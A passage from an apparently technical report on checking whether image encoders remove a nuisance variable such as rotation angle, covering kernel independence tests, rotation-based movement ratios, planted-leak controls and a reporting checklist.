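L_ij is 1 if images i and j have the same angle and 0 otherwise. K_ij is the similarity of their representations, usually a Gaussian function of distance, and K̃_ij is K_ij minus the averages of its row and column, plus the average of all entries in K.

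In an example with two upright and two turned digits, each representation has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with the other one at the same angle and 0.2 with each of the two at the other angle. Every row averages 0.55, so K̃ is 0.45, 0.25 and −0.35 for these three cases. The entries for same-angle pairs sum to 4 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.8, and dividing by 16 gives an HSIC of 0.175. When the two angles are equally common, HSIC is exactly one eighth of MMD², the squared maximum mean discrepancy described earlier, so the two tests are equivalent. HSIC also works for continuous angles if L measures how close two angles are.

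The value needs a comparison, which again comes from shuffling the labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an HSIC at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The four images in the example can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The other two divisions give an HSIC of 0.025, but even the strongest possible result would occur in a third of all shuffles, so four images are too few for a conclusive test. With thousands of images and 999 shuffles, p can be as low as 0.001. The shuffle is valid only if the images are independent, so the test should use one copy of each source image.

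With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC, like MMD, is zero only if the representation and the nuisance are independent. No single probe offers that guarantee. With limited data, a non-significant result means only that the test found no dependence with this kernel and sample size. This is why the earlier test on tweets missed the link with race in small samples but often found it in larger ones.

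These tests also become less likely to detect a real dependence as dimensions are added. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) find that this chance of detection, called power, falls polynomially with dimension in a fair comparison. They argue that the belief that the tests cope well with many dimensions confuses estimating the statistic with deciding whether it is zero.

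To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose each coordinate has variance 1, the average representations at two angles are 1 apart, and the test allows 5% false alarms. In many dimensions, if the kernel's width is close to the typical distance between points, MMD² behaves much like the squared distance between the two averages.

| Dimensions | Power with 100 images per angle | Power with 1,000 images per angle |
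|---|---|---|
| 16 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 128 | About 86% | Over 99% |
| 2,048 | About 20% | Over 99% |

The best possible classifier would be right 69% of the time in every row. With just 200 training images in 2,048 dimensions, even a linear probe would be right only about 53% of the time.

Some kinds of dependence are even harder to detect. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) examines a related test, based on distance correlation, for dependence between two high-dimensional vectors. If their coordinates are uncorrelated but depend on each other nonlinearly, the test has trivial power, meaning that it detects the dependence no more often than it would give a false alarm on independent vectors. This matters more for nuisances that take many numbers to describe, such as the lighting across a whole scene, than for a single angle.

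### Rotating the input

None of the tests so far can detect the earlier encoder whose codes changed with every rotation but had the same distribution at every angle. That requires an intervention: rotate an image, encode both versions and measure how far the representation f moves. Dividing by the typical distance between different images gives the movement a scale:

movement ratio = average ‖f(rotated x) − f(x)‖ / average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

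An encoder is invariant to rotation if f(rotated x) equals f(x), so this tests the definition directly. A ratio of zero means the encoder is invariant for the images and angles tested. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the ratio is undefined.

Suppose an encoder places an upright 7 at (0, 0), a turned 7 at (0, 1), an upright 1 at (4, 0) and a turned 1 at (4, 1). Rotation moves each digit by 1, and different digits are 4.06 apart on average, so the ratio of the first distance to the second is 0.25. Dividing the second coordinate by ten lowers the ratio to 0.025, but the angle can still be read perfectly from that coordinate. A small ratio doesn't show that the angle is gone, so a researcher should also check whether the movements share a direction. If they do, as here, the average representation differs between the angles, and a linear probe can use the difference.

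Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) measured learned invariance in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes to make pairs of images that differed only in one transformation, such as a rotation or a blur. They then divided the distance between the representations of a pair by the average distance between the representations of any two images in the dataset. They trained a separate network with each of 18 transformations.

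| Test images | Movement under the transformation used in training | Movement under other transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs in ten classes | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Training made the networks much less sensitive to a transformation but not invariant to it. This reduction in sensitivity carried over fully to new objects but only partly to very different images, so a ratio measured on one dataset may not hold for another.

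In a second experiment, Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured how far the representations moved when they changed only the object or only the photograph. They also trained a new linear output layer to identify the object or the class of photograph. There were ten of each, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| What the network learned to classify | Movement when the object changes | Accuracy for the object | Movement when the photograph changes | Accuracy for the photograph's class |
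|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without pasted objects | 0.21 | 56% | 0.99 | 89% |
| Photographs, ignoring pasted objects | 0.08 | 15% | 1.00 | 97% |
| Pasted objects, ignoring photographs | 0.99 | 100% | 0.13 | 13% |
| Objects on a black background | 0.11 | 25% | 1.00 | 28% |

Training with irrelevant objects reduced both the movement and the accuracy, but accuracy was still above chance when the movement was only 0.08. In the photograph columns, changing the photograph moved the representation equally far in the first and last networks, yet a linear layer identified the photograph's class with 89% accuracy in one and 28% in the other. How far the representation moves doesn't determine how well a linear layer can read the variable, so a claim that the variable has been removed may need both measurements.

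A related method tests whether the representation changes predictably when the input changes, a property called equivariance. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier work that learned how the features change when the image changes. The features are invariant where that learned change is close to zero.

Intervention requires control over the input. Ordinary datasets rarely record how one image differs from another. CIFAR-10 has pictures of cats, as Speicher and colleagues note, but no record of their poses, and two pictures of cats in different poses would also show different animals and backgrounds. Biologists can't sequence the same cell in two laboratories, because sequencing destroys it, so they must rely on pooled scores. With digits, a useful control for the pixel blending mentioned earlier is to rotate the image away and back again and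 measure how far that alone moves the representation.

### Planting a known leak

Every test in this report can come back negative because it is too weak. A planted-nuisance control checks for this: add a known amount of information about the nuisance to the representation, run the whole test again and see whether it responds. The series of doses that Laiho and colleagues used is one model. With Y for the original data and Z for the corrected data, each step is

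(1 − p)·Y + p·Z,

where p rises from 0 to 1. A researcher could do the same with any method that edits a finished representation.

The doses in such a series measure distance, not information. If the edit is a linear projection, as in LEACE, every mixture short of p = 1 is reversible and holds exactly as much information about the nuisance as the original. That suits neighbour counts and maps. For a probe that standardises its coordinates, it is better to control how reliable the leak is:

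1. For each image, write down its true angle with probability f, and otherwise an angle drawn at random from the five.
2. Assign a fixed random vector to each angle, and add the vector for the written angle to the image's representation.
3. Repeat the test with smaller values of f and shorter vectors until it no longer detects the leak.

If the vectors are long enough for a probe to read, the planted leak alone allows an accuracy of 0.20 + 0.80f. With f = 0.05, the accuracy is 0.24, which corresponds to only 0.007 bits of information about the angle. On 10,000 test images, that accuracy is ten standard errors above chance, so a good probe should detect the leak. If the probe detects it but finds nothing in the untouched representation, that representation is unlikely to contain a leak of the same form and strength. A leak in another form, such as one that a linear probe can read only within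 each digit, needs its own control.

### What to report with a removal claim

Someone who claims that an encoder has removed a nuisance variable should report:

- **Probes:** each family and size, the settings tried, the number of training images and how the final probe was selected. At least one probe should be nonlinear.
- **Chance level:** the accuracy of guessing, with a confidence interval around the probe's accuracy that treats copies of one source image as a group.
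- **Planted leak:** its form, and the weakest version that each test detected.
- **Maps:** several perplexities and random seeds, chosen before colouring the points by the nuisance, with every resulting map.
- **Data:** the same images, nuisance values and layer for the map and the probe.
- **Movement:** if the claim is invariance rather than independence, the movement ratio for the same images, including any new angles that the claim covers.
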